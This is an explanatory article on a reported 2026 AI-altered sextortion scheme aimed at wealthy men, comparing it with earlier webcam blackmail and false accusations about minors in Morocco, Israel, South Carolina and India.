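# The AI sextortion scheme reported to target wealthy Israelis and Americans

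## The June 2026 warning and the terms needed to follow it

On 10 June 2026 Ori Segal, chief executive of the Israeli cybersecurity company Cyvore, warned of a new kind of extortion aimed at wealthy men. A man answers a video call from a stranger and sees a naked woman. After the call, the criminals alter the recording so that the woman looks like a 12-year-old girl. They then threaten to report him as a sex offender unless he pays. The Jerusalem Post published Segal's account that evening in *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans*. The article quotes only Segal, and every detail of the scheme comes from him.

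### Sextortion and deepfakes

Sextortion is extortion by a threat to release sexual images of the victim or to make a sexual accusation. Some writers also use the word for officials who demand sex in return for a permit or teachers who demand it for a grade. *Online Sexual violence*, from the Association of Rape Crisis Centers in Israel, applies the term online to using sexual materials against someone to get more such material or to force some other act. The criminals Segal describes want money, but the material they hold differs from the nude pictures used in the familiar kind of sextortion. The victim may be sitting at his desk in a suit, and the threat depends on what he appears to be watching.

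A deepfake is an image, video or voice made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something that did not happen. Definitions differ in their details. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people make and detect such material, requires that a deepfake create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) covers AI-made or AI-altered content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would pass as authentic. The girl in Segal's scheme is an adult with a changed face, so she is not an existing person. But the call did take place, and the altered recording, though it leaves the man's own image unchanged, misrepresents what he saw, so it seems to fit either definition.

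Face alteration means changing only the face in existing footage and leaving the body, movement and setting as filmed. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025), a paper on a collection of forged faces, distinguishes face swapping, which puts one person's face on another's body, from attribute manipulation, which changes a feature such as age or hairstyle and keeps the rest. Either a swap or a change of apparent age could produce the recording that Segal describes, but he refers only to "very special AI tools".

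In a live deepfake, the alteration happens during the call. Such fakes used to be unconvincing, but according to *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), this is no longer true. The paper mentions an attacker who posed as a Ukrainian diplomat in a meeting with a high-ranking US senator. Segal's scheme doesn't need a live deepfake. The woman on the screen is an adult, either live or in an old recording, and the alteration happens after the call. A man who checked the picture for signs of AI during the call could correctly conclude that it was genuine.

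### The scheme from first search to demand

The criminals first choose a man to target. Segal says they go after high-net-worth individuals, meaning people with large financial assets (the article sets no threshold), and particularly those in relationships. He calls these targets "people with something to lose", whether that is a relationship or a respectable career. Wealth lets a man make a large payment, and the risk to his marriage or job gives him a reason to pay. Segal says many criminal groups use LinkedIn and Facebook to assess their targets, and that the information is easy to find online.

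Segal says that criminal groups even draw up a psychological profile of the target, as part of the same research, to find the most effective moment to call. He does not describe such a moment, but the callers would presumably rather reach a man who is alone than one at dinner with his family. In the one case he recounts, the victim was with his wife, and the scheme came to light.

The man then receives a request for a video call. If he accepts, he sees the woman naked and performing a sexual act. This is an unsolicited nude call, in which a stranger shows nudity as soon as the other person answers, in order to record that person watching. The man has only answered and looked; he has not flirted with anyone, undressed or sent a picture. Segal says that the victim later sees himself watching the woman, so the callers must be recording his face as well as her.

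After the call, the criminals alter the woman's appearance to make her look like a child. In the article, the reporter's paraphrase says they manipulate only her face, but Segal's own words, "change the figure of the woman that you just saw into a child", could mean the whole body. The paraphrase is probably the better guide because it includes reasons.

One of these is realism. Segal says that a video with only the face altered looks more realistic than a scene that AI has made from nothing. The room, the movement and the man's half of the picture are real, and the man remembers the call. Segal also says that the "target audience is more responsive to what is on screen", which is less clear. He may mean the man during the call, who reacts to a real woman as he would not react to a child or an obvious fake, and whose reaction is recorded. Or he may mean the man afterwards, who recognises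 the scene when the clip arrives. Either reading gives the criminals a reason to film a real call and then alter the video.

The man then gets a message, which in Segal's version begins, "Hey, we have some evidence about you". Segal says the man does not know at this point what the senders are talking about. Then they send stills or part of the video, and he sees himself watching what looks like a child in a sexual act. Sexual images of minors are called child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. Some laws extend the term to altered or computer-made images, so merely having the clip on a phone may be legally dangerous.

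The criminals then demand a fee in return for not reporting the man as a sex offender. Segal says they use the whole sequence to create panic and urgency, so that the target hands over large amounts of money before he has time to think.

Segal uses a Hebrew saying to explain why an innocent man would pay: "Lech tokhich she'ein lecha achot", or "go and prove that you don't have a sister". Becher (2021), in *Prove that you don't have a sister*, explains that Israelis use the expression when someone makes an allegation without evidence and leaves the accused to prove it false. Segal's point is that innocence is hard to prove and that the label of "pedophile" is particularly devastating. The saying fits the scheme, though not perfectly, because the accuser in the saying has no evidence, while these criminals have a recording of a real call with the man's real face in it. He has to admit to the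 call and then persuade people that the girl was a grown woman, and he may well have no copy of the original to show them.

### What Segal reports and what he expects

Segal was more confident about some of these claims than others. He stated as fact that the attempts so far had mostly hit people in the United States, that the scheme originated with Middle Eastern criminal networks, and that it came to light only by chance, because one of the victims was with his wife at the time. He did not explain why her presence mattered. Most likely, she also saw the screen and knew that the woman on it was an adult.

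The rest is forecast or guesswork, as the wording usually shows. Segal predicted that the attempts would soon expand to Israelis. "I think this is a well-organized group", he said, one that had invested a lot of money and did not fear law enforcement. He expected it to call in bulk, "like mass market", and the reporter describes him as "theorizing" when he put the takings at hundreds of thousands of dollars. "I'm guessing many people will pay", he said, to put the matter behind them. He also thought it unlikely that most of those targeted had gone to the police, since they would fear that nobody would believe them. If he is right, the scheme is hard to measure, because the police will hear little about it whether it is common or very rare.

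The mass market is somewhat at odds with the psychological profile, because a group that studies each man to find the right moment to ring him cannot also ring great numbers of men in an hour unless software does most of the studying. Segal may expect it to, because he thinks the cost of this kind of crime is collapsing. In The Jewish Chronicle he discussed the fraud against Arup, an engineering company whose employee approved a £20 million transfer in January 2024 after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Segal estimated that the fakes would have cost the criminals $1 million at the time and about $200,000 when he spoke. He forecast that a year after that, anyone with a credit card would be able to buy a full deepfake for perhaps $10. These are a businessman's round-number estimates, but they explain why he treats a scheme against a few rich men as the start of something larger.

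The top of the Post's article leaves out most of these distinctions. The summary under the headline says that "Israeli cybersecurity experts" warn that the fraud "is spreading from the US to Israel", but the article's text cites only one expert, Segal, who predicts that it will spread there. The title that the page passes to search engines goes further, saying that the scam already "targets high-profile Israelis and Americans". Only the headline is close to what Segal said, with a single "expert warns" and the advice that Israelis and Americans "should prepare".

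### Segal and Cyvore

Segal has spent most of his career starting and selling companies. Ynetnews' *From mom's inbox to global clients* traces his career from iApps, an iPhone app developer he founded in 2008, to Mugo, a social music-streaming platform that the French company Deezer bought in 2020. He also spent seven years at Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Two brothers, Yiftach and Yoav Rotem, run the technical side of Cyvore and brought Segal in because they wanted someone with business experience. His background doesn't count against his warning, but he gave it as the head of a firm that sells fraud protection, not as a police officer or an examiner of video evidence.

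CTech's *Cyvore emerges from stealth to secure digital workspaces* dates the company's founding to August 2024 and lists ten employees and $2.5 million of investment, most recently in April 2025. Ynetnews puts the total investment at $4 million, with another round in progress, and names Israel's National Cyber Directorate among the clients. The Post calls Cyvore a "major" Israeli cybersecurity company, which is generous given these figures, though a small company can have important customers.

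Cyvore sells "workspace security" software, which monitors the channels employees use to talk to each other and to outsiders, such as Zoom, WhatsApp and Slack. It looks for fraud, especially phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or money. An earlier profile in The Jerusalem Post describes three components: a visual scanner that looks for impersonation, an engine that searches the internet for data attackers have already stolen, and a third component that analyses language for signs of psychological manipulation, including deepfakes. A fraud that combines a video call, a deepfake and panic is very close to what Cyvore offers to stop, so Segal has a commercial interest in people's fear of it.

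The article also directs readers to one of the company's products. Segal mainly advises people not to answer video calls from unknown numbers, and to hang up at once if such a scene appears. For links to private video calls, he recommends ScanMySMS, Cyvore's free web tool for checking whether a link is safe, and the article gives the address. Cyvore benefits from each use. The tool collects anonymised reports from its users, according to Ynetnews' *Phishing explodes beyond email as attackers flood every workplace channel*, in which Yoav Rotem says that helping the public "also strengthens our intelligence network". *From Side Project to Strategic Acquisition*, Cyvore's announcement that it had bought the tool, describes a "feedback loop" between the free service and the protection it sells to businesses. The National Cyber Directorate has recommended ScanMySMS against phishing, so it may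 well be effective. People can also submit phone numbers to it, according to the earlier profile in The Jerusalem Post, so a man could check an unknown caller who had sent no link, provided he did so before answering.

Segal's statistics also deserve some caution. He told the Post that phishing attempts had risen by 2,500% in the last two years. Ynetnews, citing Cyvore's own data, gives the same percentage for the much longer period since late 2022. Segal counts 34 billion attacks a day in CTech's profile and 15 billion in the Post's later one, although he describes the threat as growing throughout. He may be counting different things. All these figures measure phishing and don't indicate how many men have received the call he describes.

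The scheme combines that video call, which the criminals record, with a false claim that the person on the other end was a minor and an altered image to support the claim. All three tactics predate June 2026. The recorded call is the oldest, since extortionists were already blackmailing people over their webcams by 2012.

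## Webcam blackmail and false claims about minors, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 the British police received only "a handful of reports a year" of webcam blackmail, in which criminals record someone undressed on a video call and demand money to keep the recording private. By 11 November 2016 police forces had alerted the National Crime Agency, which deals with organised crime in Britain, to 864 cases that year, compared with 385 in all of 2015. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2016), which published these figures, thought the true number was much higher because so many victims did not come forward. About three-fifths of the victims were 30 or younger and only a fifth were over 40, so most were not the established, well-off men whom Segal describes.

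British police traced many of the attempts to organised groups in the Philippines, Ivory Coast and Morocco. The BBC correspondent Angus Crawford calls the Philippines the "global capital of this kind of crime" in *Online crime gangs 'prey on fear' to target men around the world*. He had seen what amounted to a call centre there, whose staff befriended men on Facebook to trick them into explicit videos. Police told him of one man who had made £1.5 million in less than a year. The Moroccan blackmailers are more relevant to Segal's warning, because their victims included men in the Gulf states and Israel.

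### How the blackmail worked in Oued Zem

Oued Zem, a city of about 95,000 people in Morocco's phosphate-mining interior, became the country's best-known centre of webcam blackmail. Yabiladi's *Sextortion victims on the rise and Moroccan scammers are to be blamed* quotes a BBC interview in which one of the city's scammers explained the method.

The scammer, a man, sets up a Facebook profile as a young woman and looks for men to befriend. When one of them answers a video call, software plays him a recording of a woman from a pornographic webcam site, which he takes for live video. The scammer can see the recording too, and he sends his messages when the woman appears to be typing. According to *What is Webcam Blackmail?*, a guide from the Irish internet safety service Webwise, the woman in such a video can smile or wave in response to the victim. The NZ Herald reported that the footage often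 shows women whom scammers had tricked earlier.

The scammer then asks the man to undress and make obscene gestures, and records him. He uploads the recording to YouTube and sends it to the man in a private message, which proves that the video exists and that he could easily publish it. Then he demands money. The scammer in Oued Zem said that each job took an hour, with 20 minutes for chatting, 20 for the video and 20 for "threatening and negotiating". He also claimed that "they all pay", but many men are known to have refused.

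Segal's scheme follows nearly the same steps, from research on Facebook to sending the victim a clip with a demand, and the woman he sees may also be an old recording. The main difference is what the victim has to do. The Oued Zem scammer had no blackmail material until his victim undressed, so he had to spend time charming him, and the call usually failed if the man kept his clothes on. Criminals in India who made unsolicited nude calls from 2020 didn't have to charm their victims first.

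### Gulf victims and their money

Wayne May, who runs an online community for victims called Scam Survivors, told the BBC in 2016 that about a third of all the scams came from Morocco. He was presumably judging from the people who contacted his site. The Moroccan police count far fewer cases than his estimate might suggest. *Morocco Records Over 300 Cases of Sexual Blackmail, Online Scams in 2019* (Hatim, 2019) reports 407 cybercrime cases in 2018 and 384 in 2019 up to early December. Most of these were online scams or sexual blackmail, but the totals don't separate the two. All the parties were Moroccan in 252 of the 2019 cases, leaving 132 that involved a foreign party. The police passed 61 cases to Interpol and another nine to the foreign ministry.

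The police figures count cases, not arrests or victims, and a single case can involve many victims. In June 2019 a 24-year-old man stood trial in El Jadida, Morocco, on charges of fraud and sexual blackmail. He had allegedly trapped more than 500 people, more than the number of cases police recorded nationwide that year. Ennaji (2019), in *Young Moroccan Stands Trial for Sextorsion of Over 500 Foreigners*, takes the details from the Moroccan newspaper Assabah. The victims came from Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan, Italy, Britain and Hong Kong. The man posed as "a wise girl" and gathered information about each victim before the conversation turned sexual. He collected more than a million dirhams (roughly $100,000) and had his victims send the money to addresses in Oued Zem. Ennaji does not make clear whether he worked from there or from El Jadida.

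A businessman from the Gulf learned that a young Moroccan had blackmailed a friend in Saudi Arabia. A complaint followed, and the police caught the blackmailer. According to Segal, his scheme also came to light because a second person knew about it.

It is harder to say whether the man in El Jadida went after rich people. He evidently looked for victims in the Gulf states, an obvious place to find money, but a million dirhams from 500 victims comes to only about $200 each. Even if only one in five paid, the average would have been about $1,000, which people who aren't wealthy could also pay. Abu Dhabi Police (2021) recorded 33 cases of cyber blackmail in the first half of 2021 and described the targets as young people, whom gangs outside the country approached through social media. The police did not say which countries the gangs worked from. Blackmailers certainly reached the Gulf, but there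 is little evidence that they singled out rich men there.

Some Moroccan blackmailers seem to have chosen men whose position gave them a reputation to protect. Barlaman Today's *Medical assistant arrested in Kenitra on charges of sextortion* (2024) describes a public clinic worker who allegedly posed on Facebook as a woman living in Dubai. He sent friend requests to politicians and members of parliament, imitated female voices to win their trust, and secretly recorded them on their webcams. These are allegations from the local press. Ten years earlier, another Moroccan had tried a similar scheme in Israel.

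### The Israeli cases of 2014

In 2014 the Israeli police received dozens of extortion complaints within two months, and they knew that a Moroccan man was behind at least some of them. According to Ynet, he posed online as a young Lebanese or Syrian woman, chatted with Arab men in Israel, and threatened to post YouTube videos of them performing sexual acts. Several of the men were well-known public figures. He used the same method as the scammers in Oued Zem, but Ynet does not connect him with the town.

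One victim, a businessman, chatted with a girl who claimed to be from Syria. She asked him to undress and perform sexual acts. "Unfortunately, I agreed", he told Ynet. The threats began two days later, and he paid $6,000. Even after paying, he feared what would happen if the video came out. "I will lose everything", he said.

An educator from northern Israel said he had done nothing of the kind. The supposed Lebanese girl asked him to turn on his camera, and he saw a young woman who did not speak. He was suspicious at first, but she blamed her speakers for the silence. A couple of days later he received nude photographs of himself, which he called fabricated, and a demand for $10,000. When he refused, the blackmailer sent the photographs to his friends and family and published them online. The educator went to the police.

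Ynet also translated a chat between the blackmailer and a victim. The blackmailer claims to have a video of the man performing sexual acts and offers him a choice between embarrassment and a compromise. The man laughs and replies that he never performed any, and the blackmailer calls him a liar.

The third man, a public figure from central Israel, accepted a friend request and exchanged messages for a few days. When the woman asked to see him naked, he deleted her from his contacts. A few days later he received a YouTube link with a picture of himself, and the Moroccan demanded $2,000 within hours. He did not pay, and he got the link removed.

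One refusal ended in public humiliation and the other in a deleted link, perhaps because of where the pictures went. YouTube can take down a page, but nobody can recall photographs sent to a man's friends and relatives. This doesn't show that paying is safer. The National Police Chiefs' Council warned in 2016 that many victims who paid faced further demands, and that some blackmailers posted the videos even after being paid.

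The demands were high for this kind of crime. The NZ Herald describes typical demands as relatively small, sometimes between £30 and £1,600. The Moroccan may have asked for more because he knew his victims had standing in their community, although men with similar reputations received very different demands. He may instead have started high to leave room for negotiation.

The claims of fabrication are hard to judge. Police Superintendent Galit Winograd, who headed the northern district's cyber unit, accepted that some of the photographs were fabricated but said that "in most of the complaints we received the photos and videos were real". A man who has undressed for a stranger has a strong reason to say that the pictures are fake, so a denial alone proves little. But given Winograd's answer, some of the men may have been telling the truth. Ordinary photo editing could put a man's face on a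 naked body in 2014, without generative AI, and these men had public profiles with pictures to copy.

The public figure from central Israel described how hard it is to convince people that something is fabricated, a problem Segal would express with a proverb 12 years later. "Even if it is fabricated and not real, go try and explain" to people, the public figure said. He also said his wife had not believed everything that was published, so she may have believed some of it.

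He did not file an official complaint because he thought the police ignored such cases unless they involved politics or national security. Winograd said her unit tried to reach suspects even when they were abroad, but that success "depends on our connections". Segal also expects most victims to avoid the police. Yet in 2014, dozens of men from a minority community in a small country complained within a two-month period. An accusation involving a child would frighten more victims into silence, though probably not all.

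### Operation Surprise Party

None of the Israeli victims Ynet interviewed mentioned an accusation involving a child. The best-documented use of that accusation comes from South Carolina prisons. In November 2018 prosecutors charged five prisoners and ten people outside prison with fraud, extortion and money laundering, according to *5 Inmates Among 15 Defendants Indicted for Wire Fraud* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina.

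From at least 2015, the prisoners used smuggled smartphones to join dating sites, posing as women of 18 or 19. They looked for young men in the armed forces, sent them nude pictures of young women found online, and asked for nude pictures in return. The texting could last from several hours to several days, according to Army Times. Then a different prisoner contacted the serviceman, pretending to be the woman's father. He said his daughter was a minor and threatened to inform the military authorities or the police unless the serviceman paid.

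The "father" often wanted the money for his daughter's counselling and medical bills, or for a new phone. This pretext probably let the serviceman feel that he was making amends to a family rather than buying its silence. In some cases another prisoner then rang as a police officer and threatened to arrest the man unless he paid more. *South Carolina Inmates Scammed Service Members Out Of Half A Million* (Keller, 2018) quotes investigators as saying that the supposed officer would claim to act "on behalf of the family" and offer to drop the matter for money. A frightened 20-year-old might not realise that a real police officer would not make such an offer.

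The servicemen sent their payments through companies such as Western Union and MoneyGram. Helpers outside prison collected the cash and passed it on by prepaid debit card or through the prisoners' own accounts. The prisoners could then spend it on the prison system's tablet services, so the money helped pay for further extortion.

The Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which investigated the scheme as Operation Surprise Party, counted 442 victims across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps who had lost more than $560,000, or about $1,270 each. In May 2021 the U.S. Attorney's Office gave lower totals in *South Carolina Inmate Sentenced to Federal Prison* of more than 300 victims and more than $350,000, which is also a little over $1,000 each. It did not explain the change, but the later figures may include only the losses that investigators could trace.

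Some victims lost much more. Wendell Wilkins, who was serving 12 years for attempted armed robbery, received at least $74,000 from at least 25 men whom investigators could identify. That averages nearly $3,000 each if there were only 25. Sharman's *Fifth South Carolina Prisoner Sentenced in "Sextortion" Scams Targeting Military Members* reports that Jimmy Dunbar, who played the father, took $29,598 from 17 victims. Wilkins received another 66 months in prison and Dunbar 46.

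Drew Goodridge, the naval investigators' agent in charge, said that the men paid because they were "fearful that they might lose their careers". Jacobo (2018) reports in *Prison inmates used contraband cellphones in 'sextortion' ring targeting military service members* that the men believed they possessed child pornography. Most employers who hear such an accusation can dismiss the worker and leave the rest to the police, but the armed forces can also investigate and prosecute their own members. One call to a commanding officer could therefore put a serviceman's pay, freedom and reputation at risk at once. The prisoners exploited this by threatening both arrest and dishonourable discharge.

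The serviceman also had no good way to check the story. He had never met the woman, her pictures were on his phone, and he had sent her pictures of himself. Her profile gave her age as 18 or 19, but he could easily believe that a girl of 17 had lied about it. Asking his superiors for help would, as far as he knew, mean confessing to a crime. Compared with that, paying $1,270 could seem minor. *What to do if you've been affected by sextortion or webcam blackmail*, advice from the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, warns that blackmailers choose an amount "just enough to encourage you to pay" and then come back for more.

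The victims' fear of military discipline was misplaced. When a reporter asked Goodridge whether they would face it, he replied that they had "committed no crimes themselves". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, several service members died by suicide after the extortion. In *SCDC Inmate Sentenced To Federal Prison for Laundering Funds* (2024), the office describes a related case in which investigators learned of the crime only because a serviceman had killed himself in December 2017. Jared Johns, an Army veteran and father of two, died in September 2018, moments after two prisoners demanded $1,189 from him. His death shows that the accusation could do terrible harm even to someone who no longer had a military career to lose.

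Segal's wealthy targets, like the servicemen, have a position to lose, but they differ in what they would believe. The prisoners needed their victim to think that the woman really might have been under 18, and they managed this with photographs from the internet and an angry phone call. A man who has just seen a grown woman on a video call will not think that she was 12, so he would pay only if he expected other people to believe it. This gives the criminals a reason to alter the recording.

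### False accusations after a webcam call

Blackmailers were combining recorded video calls with false accusations before the prisoners in South Carolina began their scheme. In September 2012 the BBC's technology programme Click interviewed a 28-year-old Frenchman who had undressed on his webcam during an online conversation with an attractive young woman. The blackmailers immediately showed him a copy of the video and threatened to report him as a paedophile unless he wired €500 to Ivory Coast. Get Safe Online's *Beware of webcam blackmail*, a British safety notice about the programme, treats such accusations as a normal part of the crime.

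The notice also describes a second approach, much like the one in South Carolina. If the victim did not pay, the "police" would typically contact him and demand a fine for his offence. Webwise reports that some gangs forged police documents to support this story and posted the videos on websites that resembled those of Interpol or a police force.

The Frenchman refused to pay, and the blackmailers gave up. Another victim in the programme paid and received further demands. A third, who could see no end to the demands, took his own life. Blackmailers have continued to use the false accusation since then. The Revenge Porn Helpline lists "allegations that you have been speaking to a minor" among their tactics for pressuring victims.

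The Frenchman's case is the closest of these to what Segal described, because the blackmailers had a recording of a real call and lied about a child. But the recording showed the Frenchman himself undressed, and nothing in the account suggests that they had a picture of a child. If he had answered the call but kept his clothes on, they would have had very little to threaten him with.

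## Nude video calls from strangers in India, 2020 to 2026

In April 2022 a 28-year-old man who worked in Noida, near Delhi, answered a video call, saw a naked woman and hung up after four seconds. Seconds later a man rang and threatened to send a recording of the "sex chat" to the victim's friends and family unless he paid 5,000 rupees (about $65). The victim told his story in ThePrint's *Mewat is India’s latest Jamtara. And sextortion is the new kill*. Jamtara is an Indian district notorious for phone fraud, and Mewat, a poor rural region south of Delhi, now has a similar reputation.

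The man had not undressed or flirted. But a video call shows both people on the screen, so a recording of the caller's screen puts the man's face beside the naked woman. A still from that recording doesn't show that he hung up after four seconds or that he never asked for the call. Unlike the webcam blackmailers in Oued Zem, these callers have blackmail material as soon as the victim answers.

Like the Moroccan scammers, the callers can use recorded footage instead of a live woman. In a 2023 case, Delhi police told a court that the accused used one phone to make the WhatsApp call and another that held obscene videos, according to ANI's *Delhi Court grants bail to man accused of making obscene video* (2023). The Moroccan scammers had to pass their footage off as a live woman for about 20 minutes, but these callers need a clip to last only a few seconds, which requires much less acting.

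Andrabi (2023) interviewed Nirali Bhatia, a psychologist who counsels victims, for *I Got A WhatsApp Video Call*. She said video call blackmail became common in India shortly after the lockdown of March 2020. Her clients had often met the blackmailer on a dating site first, and she described the direct WhatsApp call as one of the newer traps.

### First contact and first demand

Some blackmailers still briefly befriend their victims first. A 21-year-old in Delhi accepted a Facebook friend request from a woman's profile and shared his mobile number. He then received a WhatsApp video call that played obscene footage, and the threats began soon after he hung up. He paid 252,000 rupees (about $2,800) in several transfers. Police registered the case on 12 January 2026 and traced the social media accounts and bank transactions to a village in Alwar district, where they arrested a 25-year-old man.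 ThePrint's *Delhi Police arrests sextortion racket kingpin from Rajasthan* (2026) reports that he admitted using fake female profiles and screen-recorded calls.

According to The Free Press Journal, a stranger messaged a 52-year-old businessman in Mumbai to ask who he was, where he lived and whether he could take a video call. He replied that he was busy. Two days later he got a video call from the same number and saw a woman undressing.

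Others were blackmailed even though they hung up immediately. Telangana Today's *Cyber thugs are back with WhatsApp video calls showing porn clips* (2021) describes a Delhi University professor who answered a call at two in the morning and was given five minutes to pay 20,000 rupees. A journalist faced a demand for 23,000. Both men blocked the callers and refused to pay, and the blackmailers eventually left them alone. Rajshekhar Rajaharia, a security researcher, thought blackmailers often hold back the video because publishing it gives the victim a reason to take the blackmailers' contact details to the police.

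When the man in Noida couldn't raise the money by the next day, the blackmailer sent his relatives and Facebook friends a link.

Politicians have received these calls too. NDTV (2021) reported that a state legislator in Madhya Pradesh complained of one in May 2021, and that police arrested a 19-year-old from Bharatpur district. Pragya Thakur, a member of parliament who uses the title of a Hindu holy woman, received a call on the night of 6 February 2022 in which a woman began to undress. Thakur hung up, but the blackmailers sent her a photograph that showed her in the same frame as a naked woman. *Honeytraps in the Mewat* (Parihar, 2022) reports that police arrested two men in their early twenties from Bharatpur eight days later. The 2023 case with the two phones involved a minister in the national government, who also hung up at once.

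It is unclear whether the callers knew who these people were. Police in the minister's case said one member of the group collected phone numbers, but that could mean researching targets carefully or just compiling a long list.

### A recording altered after the call

In November 2021 a 33-year-old schoolteacher in Kashmir was sitting with his family when he got a WhatsApp call from an unknown number. He was on Covid vaccination duty and assumed the caller wanted to ask about a certificate. He saw only a dark screen with a few blinking lights, and he hung up after nine seconds. Minutes later a blackmailer sent him a video of himself on the call, with nude footage added, and then demanded 100,000 rupees (about $1,300).

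The teacher's case is the Indian one most like the alteration Segal describes, because the criminals recorded his face on a real call and changed what he seemed to be watching. This happened years before Segal's warning, and nothing in Andrabi's account suggests that they used AI. Inserting footage into a dark half of the screen is presumably much easier than making a grown woman look like a child.

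The blackmailer also sent screenshots that seemed to show him sharing the video with the teacher's Facebook friends. The teacher asked the friends, who knew nothing about it, and realised that the screenshots were also fake. He had told his father about the call immediately, and they went to the police. When he later described the fraud on Facebook, more than a hundred people replied that they had faced it too. He still suffered from depression for the next year.

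### The caller who poses as a police officer

Police in Mewat described three stages of the blackmail to ThePrint. The blackmailer first asks for money directly. If the victim blocks him, he calls again from another SIM card. Finally, he pretends to be from the Delhi police's cybercrime unit, accuses the victim of watching or distributing pornography, and offers to drop the case for a fee. The man in Noida got this third kind of call two days after his relatives received the link. His caller-identification app displayed "Delhi Police Crime Branch", and the caller asked for 20,000 rupees, four times the original demand, to remove a video from YouTube. The man realized the call was fake, but he was too frightened to go to the real police.

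The fake officer presents the blackmail payment as a bribe or a fee. He also contacts the victim when he might be thinking of calling the police, and lets him believe that they are already involved. Blackmailers put some effort into the impersonation. Police who arrested a 50-year-old man from Mewat found that he used photographs of senior Delhi officers as his WhatsApp profile pictures, according to IANS's *Sextortion on the rise; Mewat continues to be nerve centre of scammers*.

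This stage can cost far more than the first demand. A Punjab and Haryana High Court order, *Jaibuna @ Jai Bhuna vs. State of Haryana* (Moudgil, 2025), reproduces the statement of a 73-year-old doctor who owns an eye hospital. In August 2024 a woman rang him on WhatsApp and persuaded him to undress during a call of almost seven minutes. She asked for 5,000 rupees, and he told her he didn't use payment apps.

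Four days later a man in police uniform appeared on a video call, claiming to be from the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's national investigative agency. He referred the doctor to a "YouTube official", who charged 300,000 rupees to delete the video from YouTube and another 698,000 to delete it from Instagram, Facebook and other sites. The next charge was $25,000 for "stamps" from the United States. The callers then claimed that the woman had killed herself and left a note naming him, and they sent him a photograph of a burning funeral pyre. He paid for her family's silence and then to satisfy a magistrate. By 31 August he had paid 13,465,500 rupees (about $160,000), nearly 2,700 times the woman's first demand. The payments ended when he confided in an employee, who had read about such frauds in newspapers.

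Another wealthy victim who undressed, the owner of a renewable energy firm in Gujarat, lost 26.9 million rupees (more than $300,000) after a first demand of 50,000, according to NDTV's *Gujarat Businessman Loses Rs 2.69 Crore In Sex Video Call Trap* (2023). The men who apparently only answered a call lost much less. The 21-year-old in Delhi paid 252,000 rupees. Another man hung up at once but paid 39,000 after a "cyber police officer" contacted him, according to Patriot's *Delhi Police arrests man from Haryana’s Nuh for sextortion* (2025). A video of a naked man is probably worth more to a blackmailer than a picture of a clothed man looking at a screen, but these are only a few cases, and the doctor and the businessman also had more money to lose.

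Victims who lose little money can still suffer great harm. A 65-year-old man received two calls, one lasting seven seconds and the other three. He paid 10,000 rupees, and when the demands continued, he left his phone at work and disappeared. His family learned of the blackmail from his call log. He came home after spending about a week praying at a temple.

In a late 2023 case in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, a fake police officer added an accusation that resembles Segal's. A 70-year-old man answered a short video call from a naked woman. A few hours later, a supposed senior police officer video-called him and accused him of having "molested a girl", his daughter told ThePrint. He paid 74,000 rupees. The family recorded one of the calls, and a colleague of the daughter recognised the officer as a man who had already retired. Police told The Tribune that someone seemed to have dubbed an old video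 of him, because the voice and lips didn't match.

The "girl" may not have been a child. Indians often use the word for a young woman, and police say in The Pioneer's *Deepfake scamster targets elderly* that the caller accused the man over the suicide of the woman in the first call. In either version, the blackmailers had no picture of a child and relied on a fake policeman to make the accusation believable.

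### Arrests, money and court cases

Mewat extends across parts of Haryana, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, so police who trace a caller there often have to work in another state. Many of its people are Meo Muslims, one of the poorest Muslim communities in the region. Residents told ThePrint that police suspect them because they are poor and Muslim, and the father of an accused truck driver said officers had framed and beaten his son. Most figures on the gangs come from the police, who have an interest in reporting high numbers.

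In August 2021 police in Alwar, a district of Rajasthan, arrested eight men and accused them of taking a total of 150 million rupees (about $2 million). One victim, an Indian living in Texas, had lost 150,000 rupees, according to Lokmat Times' *8 arrested on charges of 'sextortion' in Rajasthan* (2021). Telangana Today reported that by that November the Alwar police had broken up at least 36 gangs and arrested 600 people, but it did not give the period covered or the number of convictions. The Tribune reported that police in a Chandigarh case described a gang of 25 to 30 people that had used more than 2,000 SIM cards in a year and took about five million rupees a month.

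Seized phones give some idea of how many people these men recorded. Patrika's *Police bust sextortion gang, seize nearly 600 explicit videos* (2025) reports that in March 2025 police in Rajasthan's Dausa district found 599 obscene videos of people on two suspects' phones. The count doesn't show how many of those people received a demand or paid.

India had no official count of online sextortion when Andrabi wrote in 2023. The national crime bureau recorded 52,974 cybercrimes of all kinds in 2021, up from 44,735 in 2019. Of the 2021 cases, 13,196 fell under the law against publishing obscene material online, which covers much more than blackmail. Bhatia said she alone had dealt with 2,000 to 3,000 victims in three years who did not want to report the crime, so the police figures probably miss most sextortion.

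ThePrint found that sextortion in Mewat was a cottage industry with no kingpins, in which anyone with a smartphone and a SIM card could take part. Police nevertheless regularly announce the capture of a "kingpin". They used the term for a 21-year-old in July 2025, according to The Week's *Sextortion racket busted in Delhi kingpin among four held* (2025), and for the man arrested over the 252,000 rupees. ThePrint's account seems nearer the truth, because the arrests have not stopped the calls. In October 2026 Delhi police arrested four more men from a Mewat gang over obscene video calls, according to the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026).

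Moving the money takes more organisation. In the hospital owner's case, police allege that a married couple moved the payments through other people's bank accounts and passed on the cash, minus a commission. The phones also leave traces. Malik reports that a man paid 50,000 rupees after a call from a fake "CBI chief". Police linked a suspect to the extortion call because someone had used the suspect's own SIM card in the same handset, which they could identify by its serial number.

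The court decisions in these cases mostly concern bail, so they don't settle anyone's guilt. Two men accused of blackmailing the minister got bail within two weeks of their arrest in July 2023, and the magistrate criticised the police for ignoring Supreme Court rules on arrests. In January 2025, Moudgil found no grounds for releasing the wife in the hospital case, who had already spent more than four months in custody. The trial court had not yet heard any of the prosecution's 25 listed witnesses. Another court noted ten complaints against the same group when it considered whether to release its members, according to LawStreet Journal. Many cases never reach court. The people police contacted about the truck driver's phones were too ashamed or frightened to testify.

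### How the Indian calls compare with Segal's account

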